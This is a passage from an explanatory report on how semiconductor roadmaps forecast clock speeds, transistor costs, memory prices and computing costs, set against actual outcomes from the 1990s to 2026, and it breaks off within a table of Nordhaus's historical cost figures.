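The roadmaps assumed that processors could keep speeding up because their supply voltage would keep falling. In the mid-2000s, leaking current stopped the voltage from falling much further, and heat began to limit clock speeds. The 2001 ITRS forecast that processors would run at 28.8 GHz (28.8 billion cycles per second) in 2016. Intel's top mainstream desktop chip that year ran at 4.0 GHz, about a seventh of the forecast. The half-pitch forecast for 2016 was right to within about a year.

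### Forecasts and actual speeds

The 1999 edition's targets are in the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reprints the 2001 edition's. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the early editions, quotes the 2007 edition, which starts from 4.7 GHz that year and allows speed to grow by at most a factor of 1.25 per generation. The table below assumes three years per generation. For the 2011 edition, the review gives a growth factor of 1.04, which the table applies to Intel's actual speed in 2011. All figures are in GHz, and the last column gives standard speeds, without the short bursts that newer chips allow.

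| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | 2011 edition's rate | Top mainstream Intel desktop chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.7 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 3.0 | 4.0 | – | – | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | – | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 4.7 | – | 3.0 |
| 2008 | 6.0 | – | 5.1 | – | 3.2 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 5.9 | – | 3.3 |
| 2011 | 10.0 | – | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
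| 2014 | 13.5 | – | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Until 2004 the forecasts were about right or too low. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) puts Intel's clocks at 400 MHz in 1997 and 2.0 GHz in 2001, growth of about 50% a year. The 1999 edition of the roadmap forecast 3.5 GHz for 2005, and Intel passed that speed in 2004. Then the growth stopped. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) notes that Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004 and that nearly ten years later no standard commercial processor had doubled that speed. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, had predicted 30 GHz by 2010, a more optimistic forecast than the roadmap's.

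IBM sold server processors that were faster than Intel's chips, at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and 5.2 GHz in 2010, so the 2007 edition started from a speed that a commercial chip had reached. But IBM's 2010 chip ran at less than half the 11.5 GHz that the 2001 edition had forecast. Intel's desktop chips didn't reach the 6 GHz forecast for 2008 until 2023, and then only in short bursts on one or two cores.

The last revision, in the 2011 edition, was much more accurate. It forecast growth of 4% a year, and Intel's top burst speed on desktop chips rose 3.6% a year, from 3.9 GHz in 2011 to 6.2 GHz in 2024.

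### From 41% a year to 4%

Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, co-chaired the working group that set the clock targets. Kahng (2013), in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, recounts that from 2001 the group tied clock growth to the expected improvement in transistor speed, 17% a year. In 2007 it acknowledged a power limit of 130 watts per chip and cut clock growth to 8% a year. Between 2009 and 2011 the transistor specialists found that transistors improving by even 13% a year would leak too much current. The likely rate of clock growth from 2013 onwards became 4% a year.

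Other accounts describe the correction as a cut from 41% to 4%. The two versions differ because 41% was the past trend of actual chips. A chart in Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) shows frequency doubling every two years, which is 41% a year. Neither the 1999 table nor the 2001 table extends that rate. Growth in the 1999 table averages 17% a year from 1999 to 2014. Growth in the 2001 table averages 32% a year up to 2005 and 17% from then to 2016, and its largest single step is 38%, from 2001 to 2002.

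Starting from the 3.8 GHz of 2004, the various rates would have led to very different speeds ten years later.

| Growth per year | Origin of the rate | Factor over ten years | Speed in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | Trend of the 1990s | 32 | 122 GHz |
| 17% | 2001 edition, long run | 4.8 | 18 GHz |
| 8% | 2007 edition | 2.2 | 8.2 GHz |
| 4% | 2011 edition | 1.5 | 5.6 GHz |
| 0.5% | Intel's desktop chips | 1.05 | 4.0 GHz |

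The 2001 edition had already cut most of the historical growth rate from its clock-speed forecast, but the long-run rate it forecast was still more than 16 percentage points too high.

### The limit on pipelining

Dennard scaling makes circuits about 1.4 times as fast in each generation, but clock speeds had been doubling each generation. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) attributes the other factor of 1.4 to pipelining. A pipelined processor splits each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and moves every instruction forward one stage per clock cycle. Each cycle must last long enough for a signal to pass through all the logic in one stage, so designers can raise the clock speed by dividing the work into more, shorter stages, even if the transistors are no faster.

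Engineers measure the length of a pipeline stage in gate delays, where one gate delay is the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four others like it. A cycle took about 32 gate delays in the 180-nanometre generation and 26 in the 130-nanometre generation. The ITRS gave several reasons why this number could not keep falling. Circuits cannot generate a clean clock pulse shorter than 6 to 8 gate delays. Storing the result at the end of each stage takes another 2 to 3, or somewhat less with faster circuits. Basic steps such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the nearest memory need about 14 to 16.

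The 2001 edition therefore set a floor of 16 gate delays per clock cycle. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) lowered it to 12 because advances in circuit design suggested that 10 to 12 was achievable. (In Kahng's later account, the limit was already 12 in 2001.) At 12 gate delays, storing results can take up a quarter of each cycle.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the forecast. The ITRS assumes that a gate delay is about 14 times the switching delay of a single transistor. Kahng's 2002 slides give that switching delay as 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 2001, so a cycle of 26 gate delays lasts 26 × 14 × 1.63 = 593 picoseconds, for a clock speed of 1.7 GHz. For 2016 the slides project a switching delay of 0.16 picoseconds, so a cycle of 16 gate delays lasts 36 picoseconds, for a clock speed of about 28 GHz. Pipelining contributes a factor of only 1.6 to the forecast rise,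 all of it before 2006. The remaining factor of ten depends on faster transistors, and hence on whether running them at full speed would be practical.

### Heat, voltage and leakage

The power that a chip uses for switching is

*activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency*

where activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a given cycle, and capacitance measures the charge each switch has to move. Voltage matters most because it enters as a square. Halving it cuts the power to a quarter.

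Under ideal Dennard scaling, voltage falls to 0.7 of its previous value in each generation and the power per square millimetre stays constant. But according to the 2001 ITRS, voltage had been falling only to 0.85 of its previous value while clock speeds doubled. With twice as many transistors per unit area, each with 0.7 of the former capacitance, power density changed by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, so it doubled every generation. Chip makers could accept the extra heat in exchange for speed as long as a bigger heat sink or a better fan was cheap.

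The targets also required large cuts in voltage. The 1999 edition listed 0.5 volts as possible by 2011 and added a goal of 0.3 volts for 2014. The 2001 edition projected a fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 still needed about 1 volt or slightly more at full speed. At the same clock speed, a circuit uses more than six times as much power at 1 volt as at 0.4.

Leakage kept the supply voltage from falling further. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. Lowering only the supply voltage slows the circuit, but if designers lower the threshold as well, the transistor no longer turns off properly. At room temperature, the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rises tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, and shrinking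 the transistor does not change this rate.

According to Kahng's slides, the 2001 edition projected that the threshold voltage would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 in 2016, and that the permitted leakage would rise a thousandfold. A transistor with a threshold of 3 millivolts would barely work as a switch. The high-k insulators introduced from 2007 reduced leakage through the gate, but they could not solve the problem of the low threshold.

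The 2001 targets would have been incompatible even if voltages had fallen as planned. Under those targets, clock speed would rise by a factor of 17 between 2001 and 2016 and the number of transistors by a factor of 32, while the capacitance of each transistor would fall to about a sixth and the square of the voltage to about an eighth. Switching power would therefore rise about twelvefold if activity stayed the same, but the power allowance would rise only from 130 watts to 288.

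The ITRS acknowledged the mismatch in a 2001 chapter, which warned that processors built in the existing way would exceed the heat limits of their packages more than twentyfold by the end of the roadmap period. The 2005 edition projected an excess of only about fourfold by 2020, but it also raised the estimate of how much heat a package could eventually remove, from 50 watts per square centimetre to 200. That change alone could explain most of the apparent improvement.

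### Did insiders see it coming?

Many engineers saw the problem years ahead, though their warnings were clearer about the cause than about the date. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that leakage below the threshold does not scale. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Dennard returned to the subject in 1995 with Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, in guidelines for the years up to 2004. They explained why the threshold could not keep falling and concluded that leakage would remain fairly manageable over that period. Jan Rabaey wrote in both the 1995 and 2003 editions of a standard textbook that power was becoming the dominant concern and that no new technology seemed ready to relieve it.

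In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed microprocessor research at Intel, showed a conference a plot of power density in successive processors as a warning. According to Semiconductor Engineering, its reference points were a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Shekhar Borkar, also of Intel, warned in print the same year that continued scaling would push power density past manageable limits, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*.

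The roadmap's clock-speed targets stayed high even after Intel cancelled Tejas, its next high-frequency design, in May 2004. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a US representative on the roadmap committee, called the coming edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions on several key scaling parameters" (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). The 2005 edition's list of reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling mentions heat only as an argument against very deep pipelines, though the same chapter warns about power elsewhere. The clock model first included a cap on total power in 2007, three years after actual speeds had levelled off. The text of the 2007 edition puts the usual maximum at about 120 watts, but a footnote to its tables allows 200.

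Two slower projections in the roadmap's own material came closer, but neither is good evidence of foresight. The 1999 edition had a separate row for signals that must cross the whole chip, which projected 3.0 GHz in 2011 and 3.6 GHz in 2014. Those figures were low because of slow wires, and designers got around that limit by spreading long signals over several cycles. Kahng's 2002 chart includes a scenario "without innovation" in design, which reaches 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014. However, it projected only 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the speed of chips then on sale.

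The warnings were easier to discount because earlier ones had been wrong. When the online reviewer asked industry insiders whether the 2007 revision showed a failure to predict or just the end of an ambitious target, only Dennard answered. He would not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but said that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. His remark is a fair defence of engineers who kept trying for lower voltages, but a weaker one of a table that showed only what would happen if they succeeded.

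### Why the committee avoided a flat line

Kahng also attributes the slow correction to the working group's belief that a model with no growth would stall innovation in devices and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. The group therefore chose 8% growth in 2007, although product frequencies were "already visibly flattening". To keep power constant at that rate, it had to assume that the share of circuits switching would fall by 5% every year, an assumption Kahng himself calls "magic".

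The concern was reasonable because the working groups for transistors, wiring and testing all derived requirements from the clock target, and suppliers would have taken a flat line to mean that nobody needed faster transistors. But the dependence also did harm. According to the 2001 chapter, the transistor group had treated the past clock trend as a requirement for future devices, so it specified very thin insulating layers and high leakage. The cut to 8% later allowed that group to lower its own target from 17% to 13%, which made leakage easier to control.

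So a positive growth rate in a roadmap table may show only that the committee wanted research to continue. The 2001 edition could be read as a forecast or as a set of targets. Its foreword states that the ITRS "predicts the main trends" over fifteen years, but Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues describe the document as written "in the spirit of a challenge". Kahng's slides list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions.

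Readers outside the industry could easily miss the difference. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chart of microprocessor clock speed from 1976 to 2016. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, shows that the data for 2001 to 2016 come from the 2002 update of the roadmap. More than a third of the chart therefore shows targets, most of them for years after the book's publication.

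### What multicore chips recovered

Manufacturers still got more transistors in every generation, which they used to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Kunle Olukotun of Stanford had argued for this in 1996, and the model in the 2001 ITRS doubled the number of cores in each generation. Intel and AMD began selling dual-core desktop chips in 2005. Five doublings would have taken a two-core chip to 64 cores by 2016. Intel's largest conventional server processor had 24 that year, and its mainstream desktop chips had four.

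The case for multiple cores rests on the power formula. The 2001 chapter compares one core with two that run at half the frequency and half the voltage. Each uses an eighth of the power, so together they do the same work with a quarter of the power. But leakage prevented designers from halving the voltage. A more realistic 20% cut in both voltage and frequency reduces each core's power to 0.8³, or about half, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and do up to 1.6 times the work.

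Adding cores also made better use of the silicon than building a larger core. Pollack's rule is the observation that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the old one in the same manufacturing technology but performs only 1.4 to 1.6 times as well. Two copies of the old design fit in about the same area as the new one and can do up to twice the work of a single copy.

Power still limited the gains from adding cores. Doubling the number of cores at the same clock speed and voltage raises switching power by about 40%, because each core has 70% of its former capacitance. The chip then has to run more slowly or leave some circuits idle. Engineers call these idle circuits dark silicon. Kahng reports that the 2001 roadmap forecast that only 2% to 6% of a chip's logic would be usable at once by about 2012. This was far too pessimistic for desktop processors, which could still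 run all their cores together, usually at a slightly lower clock speed.

How much a program gains depends on how much of its work can proceed in parallel. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up on *n* cores as

*1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)*

where *p* is the share of the work that can be divided. On 16 cores, a program that is half parallel runs 1.9 times as fast, one that is 90% parallel 6.4 times, and one that is 99% parallel 13.9 times. Ten years of clock growth at 17% would have made nearly every program that was not waiting for memory 4.8 times as fast. To get the same gain from 16 cores at an unchanged clock, a program has to be at least 84% parallel, and somebody usually has to rewrite it.

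Web servers, which handle many separate requests, could easily divide their work among several cores, as could image rendering and many scientific simulations. Programs in which each step needs the result of the one before gained almost nothing from extra cores and had to rely on designs that completed more instructions per cycle. One such design was Intel's Core 2 of 2006, which outperformed the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 at a lower clock speed. The matrix arithmetic of neural networks is almost entirely parallel, so the end of clock growth held it back much less.

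## Did the cost of a transistor fall as forecast?

The cost of a transistor fell, but more slowly than the roadmaps called for. Around 2000 the ITRS target was a fall of 29% a year. Intel published two versions of its figures for 2004 to 2012, which imply falls of 15% and 23% a year. Since about 2012 many chip designers have seen little or no further fall. Memory costs stayed close to the roadmap for longer, and in 2016 the cost per bit was about what the 2001 edition had forecast.

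### The roadmaps' cost targets

The 1992 roadmap was the first to treat the cost of production as a key measure, according to Spencer and Seidel. It forecast that processing costs would fall from $4.00 per square centimetre to $3.50 by 2007. This forecast served as a budget, with 35% allotted to lithography and 25% to wiring layers and etching. Together with the planned rise in gates per square centimetre, it implies that the cost per gate would fall by about 17% a year. Later editions forecast a faster fall. The table gives their figures in microcents, or millionths of a cent.

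| Edition | Item | Start | End | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Logic gate, processing only | 3,300 (1992) | 220 (2007) | 17% |
| 1994 | Processor transistor | 1,000 (1995) | 20 (2010) | 23% |
| 1994 | DRAM bit | 17 (1995) | 0.2 (2010) | 26% |
| 2001 | Transistor in a high-performance processor | 97 (2001) | 0.54 (2016) | 29% |
| 2001 | DRAM bit | 7.7 (2001) | 0.042 (2016) | 29% |

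The 2000 update and the 2001 edition call their figures "affordable cost". According to the glossary of *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the committee took average selling prices from analysts' reports and subtracted a typical gross margin, 35% for DRAM and 60% for processors, so a processor that sold for $500 had an affordable cost of $200. The committee then extended the historical trend separately from its forecasts of chip size and density. The 29% therefore reflects what buyers had come to expect, rather than what engineers thought a factory could achieve.

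The 2001 targets for cost and density are hard to reconcile. At 97 microcents each, the 276 million transistors in a high-performance processor cost about $270 in 2001. At 0.54 microcents each, the 8.8 billion transistors forecast for 2016 would cost $48. The forecast kept the chip's area the same, so manufacturers would have had to cut the cost per finished square centimetre by more than 80%. The ITRS acknowledged that slower growth in transistors per chip would put pressure on the industry to find savings in the design of chips and whole systems.

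The starting point for the forecasts also changed between editions. For 2001, the 2000 update gives a cost of 525 microcents per transistor for a mainstream processor in production, and the 2001 edition gives 107. Most of this difference probably comes from a change of definition. The earlier figure is for a processor with only a small on-chip memory, while the later one includes an extra megabyte of memory, which lowers the average by adding about 50 million small, tightly packed transistors.

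### What happened to wafer costs

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) expresses the cost of a transistor as the cost of processing each unit area of good silicon multiplied by the area each transistor takes up. He shows that the roadmaps' target follows if the processing cost per unit area stays constant and the area per transistor halves with every generation. The cost of a transistor then falls by 21% a year if a generation lasts three years, or 29% a year if it lasts two.

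Flamm cites an estimate that processing costs per square centimetre of wafer rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. The cost of usable silicon rose more slowly, because a growing share of each wafer worked. The industry also moved periodically to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. In 2005 Intel expected a move to 450-millimetre wafers to do this again at its 22-nanometre node. That move didn't happen, and by the 14-nanometre node of 2014 Intel was paying about two and a half times as much per square millimetre as in 2002.

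An Intel engineer put the production cost of a 130-nanometre wafer at $2,500 to $4,000 in 2001. If that refers to a 300-millimetre wafer, the cost was $3.50 to $5.70 per square centimetre. Applying Intel's index to that range gives $4.40 to $7.00 for the 65-nanometre process that Intel used for most of 2007, compared with the $3.50 forecast in 1992.

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. The next table shows this figure for two Intel processors, the Pentium 4 of 2002 (55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres) and the Core M of 2014 (1.3 billion transistors on 82 square millimetres). The wafer costs are the midpoints of Flamm's ranges, and the calculation assumes that 80% of each wafer becomes working chips.

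| | 130 nm (2002) | 14 nm (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a processed 300 mm wafer | $3,250 | $8,090 |
| Working silicon | 56,500 mm² | 56,500 mm² |
| Transistors per mm² | 0.38 million | 16 million |
| Working transistors per wafer | 21 billion | 900 billion |
| Cost per billion transistors | $150 | $9 |
| Cost per transistor | 15 microcents | 0.9 microcents |

The cost of a transistor fell seventeenfold in twelve years, or 21% a year, while the 2001 roadmap called for a 64-fold fall over the same period. The shortfall was hidden at first because the roadmap's affordable cost had started well above the wafer cost. In 2002 the roadmap's figure for a high-performance processor was 69 microcents per transistor, more than four times the wafer cost in the table. By 2016 the figure was 0.54 microcents, but Intel was still using its 14-nanometre process, which cost about 0.9 microcents per transistor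 before packaging and testing. Even with the cheapest wafer in Flamm's range and no defects, the cost would have been slightly above the target.

### Intel's two histories

Intel showed its investors an index of cost per transistor in 2012 and a revised one in 2015. Flamm read the values off both charts. A transistor at the 22-nanometre node cost 11% of what it had cost at 90 nanometres in the 2012 version, and 26% in the 2015 version. The original index implies that the cost fell 23% a year between 2004 and 2012, and the revised index implies 15%.

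The later version also changes the pattern of the slowdown. The 2012 figures show costs falling by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by 18% a year after 2007. The 2015 figures show a slower fall throughout, but it speeds up at 14 nanometres, which suited Intel's argument that Moore's law still held. Flamm thinks Intel probably switched from measuring density on real chips to using a theoretical area per transistor. He also finds it puzzling that the area shrinks by exactly 38% at each of five successive nodes, since real averages would vary.

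The 2015 figures nevertheless show why the cost of a transistor could not fall by the roadmap's 29% a year. With new nodes every two years, a 38% cut in area lowers the cost by 21% a year. A 7% annual rise in processing costs reduces that decline to about 16%.

Delays slow the annual fall in cost further. Intel forecast that a transistor would cost 41% less at its 10-nanometre node than at 14 nanometres. If the node had arrived in 2017, as planned, that would have been a fall of 21% a year. It arrived in 2019, and Flamm calculates that the same saving then amounts to 9.7% a year.

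### Did costs stop falling at 28 nanometres?

Zvi Or-Bach has argued since 2012 that the cost of a transistor has stopped falling. He runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking transistors in layers, so he has a commercial interest in the end of ordinary shrinking. Or-Bach (2012) based the claim on a chart by the consultancy IBS, which suggested that transistors might cost more at 20 nanometres than at the previous node. By 2014 he had added a GlobalFoundries chart of rising lithography costs and an Nvidia chart of rising wafer prices.

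Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM questioned this evidence in a conference keynote. According to the design-software company Cadence, he pointed out that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single IBS report, which was based on a model. Foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, publish little about their costs.

But the claim has support beyond IBS. Flamm lists public complaints from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nanometres for five years. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would continue to rise. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* reports that a Samsung executive also presented 28 nanometres as the node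 with the lowest cost per transistor there would ever be. Samsung had 28-nanometre capacity to sell at the time, but a foundry has little reason to tell customers that its newest process is poor value.

More recent statements support this. In a 2019 interview, Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, called 28 nanometres the "value node", according to a reader comment on Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a conference course in 2023 that the usual 30% saving per generation had stalled at 28 nanometres and that costs had been flat since. Google buys many advanced chips, so Shah's view is stronger evidence than a consultant's model.

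Intel maintained until September 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling. Flamm has found no such claim from the company since. Geoff Yeap, who led the development of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, said that it met its targets "at the projected cost", according to Lammers. The process increases density by about 15%, so a transistor becomes cheaper only if the wafer costs less than about 15% more, which can't be determined from Yeap's statement.

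### Volume and fixed costs

Intel and its critics could both have been right, because they were counting different costs. Intel's index covers processing. A company that buys from a foundry also pays for the design and for a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres.

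A $14 million mask set adds $2,800 per wafer if a product needs 5,000 wafers, about a third of the processing cost. If the product needs only 500, the masks add $28,000 per wafer, more than three times the processing cost. Design costs are also spread over the number of chips sold. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost $170 million at 28 nanometres and $270 million at 14. The extra $100 million adds $1 per chip if the company sells 100 million chips and $100 if it sells a million.

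Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 and made dozens of models from each design, so these costs hardly affected it. But they could outweigh a small producer's savings on silicon. Manufacturers responded by expanding old factories. Flamm cites a forecast that capacity for 200-millimetre wafers would grow by almost 20% by 2020, although those factories can't run the newest processes. He calls this expansion unprecedented.

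The 28-nanometre node was probably the cheapest for chips made in small or moderate numbers. For those made in the largest numbers, costs kept falling for several more generations, but more slowly than before.

Static memory cells stopped shrinking at about the 5-nanometre node. After that, every increase in wafer prices made on-chip memory more expensive, so new processes became less worthwhile even for large producers. If half of a chip is memory and a new process halves the area of everything else, the chip shrinks to 75% of its former area. It then costs as much as before if the wafer price rises by a third.

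In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the technology analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) estimates that the cost per transistor was roughly flat up to the 3-nanometre generation and started to rise at 2 nanometres. He puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and about $11 with A16, the successor to its 2-nanometre process. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident in the rise than in the exact figures. His plausible range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars.

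One cause is the price of factories. Bajarin estimates that building capacity for 50,000 advanced wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre process and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for the newest two processes. Manufacturers used to keep 60% to 70% of their equipment from one generation to the next, but much of it is unsuitable for gate-all-around transistors and for power wiring on the back of the chip.

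### Memory, and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

The 2001 target for DRAM in 2016, 0.042 microcents per bit, equals 45 cents per gigabit. Adding back the 35% margin gives a selling price of about 70 cents. DRAM makers charged computer manufacturers roughly 40 to 55 cents per gigabit in 2016. The fifteen-year forecast was therefore slightly too high, even though DRAM makers never built the giant chips that earlier roadmaps had projected.

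But the fall was very uneven. The Bank of Korea's index of DRAM export prices, which Flamm reproduces, fell by an average of 34% a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2011, then rose by 2% a year over the next five years. The index probably uses fixed weights, so it may miss some of the saving from newer chips, but the declines in other memory price indexes slowed too. By 2011 three companies, Samsung, Hynix and Micron, had 80% to 90% of DRAM sales, and Micron was telling investors that the limits of shrinking were slowing its growth in output. The IRDS (2016) predicted that DRAM makers would stop shrinking cells and start stacking them, as flash makers had, if the savings became too small. Flash export prices kept falling, by 13% a year between 2011 and 2016.

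Demand for AI hardware then caused a shortage. The spot price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from about $7 in September 2025 to more than $20 by late November. Per gigabit, it rose from about 44 cents, close to the 2016 price, to at least $1.25. Prices for advanced wafers rose much less. Press reports in late 2025 put most of TSMC's planned increases for 2026 at under 10%.

In January 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper* (Wong, Koch and Chiang) described customers who could not get enough processors, DRAM or flash, at a time when improvements in chip cost had "slowed to a crawl". By April, according to Bajarin, buyers had reserved almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI chips, into 2028. Stacked chips also cost more to make than the same number of separate chips because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance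 of working after assembly, about 89% of stacks work.

Most of the jump in memory prices reflects scarcity, and prices could fall again once new factories open. DRAM has gone through many such cycles, so the measured trend depends on the end date. The price of a bit fell substantially from 2016 to the low of 2023, but barely fell from 2016 to September 2025.

### Why economists disagree about processor prices

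The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel concluded that official US statistics were mostly wrong to show processor prices almost levelling off, because of errors in measurement. The producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, by 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and by 3% a year from then until early 2015, when the government stopped publishing it. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), they estimate that prices fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, when the official index fell by only 6% a year.

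Byrne and colleagues object to the "matched-model" method, which follows the price of the same product over time. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and then introduces one that is 50% faster, also for $300. The index falls if Intel cuts the old chip's price to $200, but it stays flat if Intel leaves that price at $300, even though a dollar now buys 50% more speed. Intel's list prices did become much less flexible during the 2000s, so Byrne and colleagues used a "hedonic" index, which estimates statistically how much buyers pay for quality and then measures how prices change with quality held constant. They measured quality with a single average of benchmark scores and used prices only from each chip's first year on sale.

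Flamm built a hedonic index from the same kind of Intel price lists, but he included many characteristics of each chip, such as its clock speed, number of cores, memory and power consumption. His results were close to the official ones.

| Period | Flamm's hedonic index, fall per year | Official index, fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 – April 2004 | 50% | 47% |
| April 2004 – January 2006 | 10% | 25% |
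| January 2006 – January 2009 | 35% | 29% |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | 13% | 11% |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | 3.5% | 4.2% |

Flamm argues that a model of chip prices needs more than a benchmark score, because other features that raise a chip's production cost also affect its price. In a simulation where the true price fell by $10, a model that used only speed estimated a fall of $75. Sawyer and So, two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rebuilt Byrne and colleagues' model to check its estimate of a 42% fall. Flamm reports that they reproduced the rapid fall, but it became far smaller when they added the chips' other characteristics.

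Flamm also tested whether Intel had begun giving hidden discounts on older chips. He compared list prices with online retail prices for 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006. But his retail data end in 2010, when Intel began a campaign to raise its profit margins and nearly stopped changing its list prices.

His own index may err in the other direction. It has a separate term for each processor architecture, and that term can absorb the improvement when a new architecture offers more speed at the old price. The index then behaves much like the matched-model index and has the same weakness when list prices don't change.

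Byrne and colleagues acknowledged a puzzle in their results. If processors were becoming cheaper so quickly, computer prices should have fallen quickly too, but they had not (quoted in Newswise, *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*). They considered mismeasured computer prices as one explanation.

Neither index directly measures the cost of a given amount of computing work. In Flamm's benchmark data, the speed of Intel's desktop processors rose 17% a year on integer programs and 25% on floating-point programs between 2005 and 2016. At unchanged chip prices, the cost of a given amount of work would have fallen 15% to 20% a year. A hedonic index can show a much larger fall because faster chips usually cost more per unit of speed. If a chip that is twice as fast normally costs four times as much, a 25% gain in speed at the same price counts as a 36% price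 cut.

Processor prices are also a poor guide to manufacturing costs. In an earlier study, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel cautioned against inferring changes in the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods. After 2010 Intel faced little competition from AMD and could keep more of any cost savings. Manufacturing costs could therefore have fallen several times as fast as the 3.5% a year that Flamm reports for prices.

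## How fast did the cost of an operation fall before AI chips?

Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by about 36% a year after inflation, or tenfold every five years. The rate varied widely from decade to decade and slowed after 2005. At the pace of 2005 to 2015, a tenfold fall on ordinary processors takes about eleven years. These figures are based on direct measurements of the price of computation, not on the cost of a transistor.

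### From clerks to microchips

The longest series runs from 1850 to 2006 and comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to desktop computers. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

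No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several measures into a chain. For devices up to about 1944 he mostly used the time needed for an addition, since almost all commercial machines did nothing else. To compare these with early computers he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which divides the information a machine handles in each operation by the average time the operation takes:

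*(6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)*

The formula assumes seven additions for every multiplication, so the average operation takes a person about 16 seconds. For computers up to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula that also counts the time spent reading data in and out. For later computers, he used instructions per second and benchmarks that time real programs, such as file compression and chess.

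Nordhaus then worked out what each device cost to use. He charged 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus operating costs. Computers probably lose value faster than 10% a year, but he points out that errors of this size hardly matter in a series that falls by a factor of seven trillion.

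An index that chains different measures together can drift. As a check, a colleague of his timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index. The two figures are close, but the check covered only arithmetic.

Nordhaus trusted the early data much less. He considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of a machine's speed could differ threefold. Speed also depended on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. A person with the lowest Japanese abacus licence was only about 10% faster than someone with a pencil.

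The table gives Nordhaus's results by period, converted from logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages. The logarithmic rates look larger; his 74% for 1985 to 1995, for example, is a yearly fall of 52%.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Years for a tenfold fall | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, not clearly different from zero | – | Clerks, mechanical calculators |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 5.1 | Vacuum tubes |
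| 1955–65 | 35% | 5.4 | Vacuum tubes, transistors |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 6.3 | Transistors |
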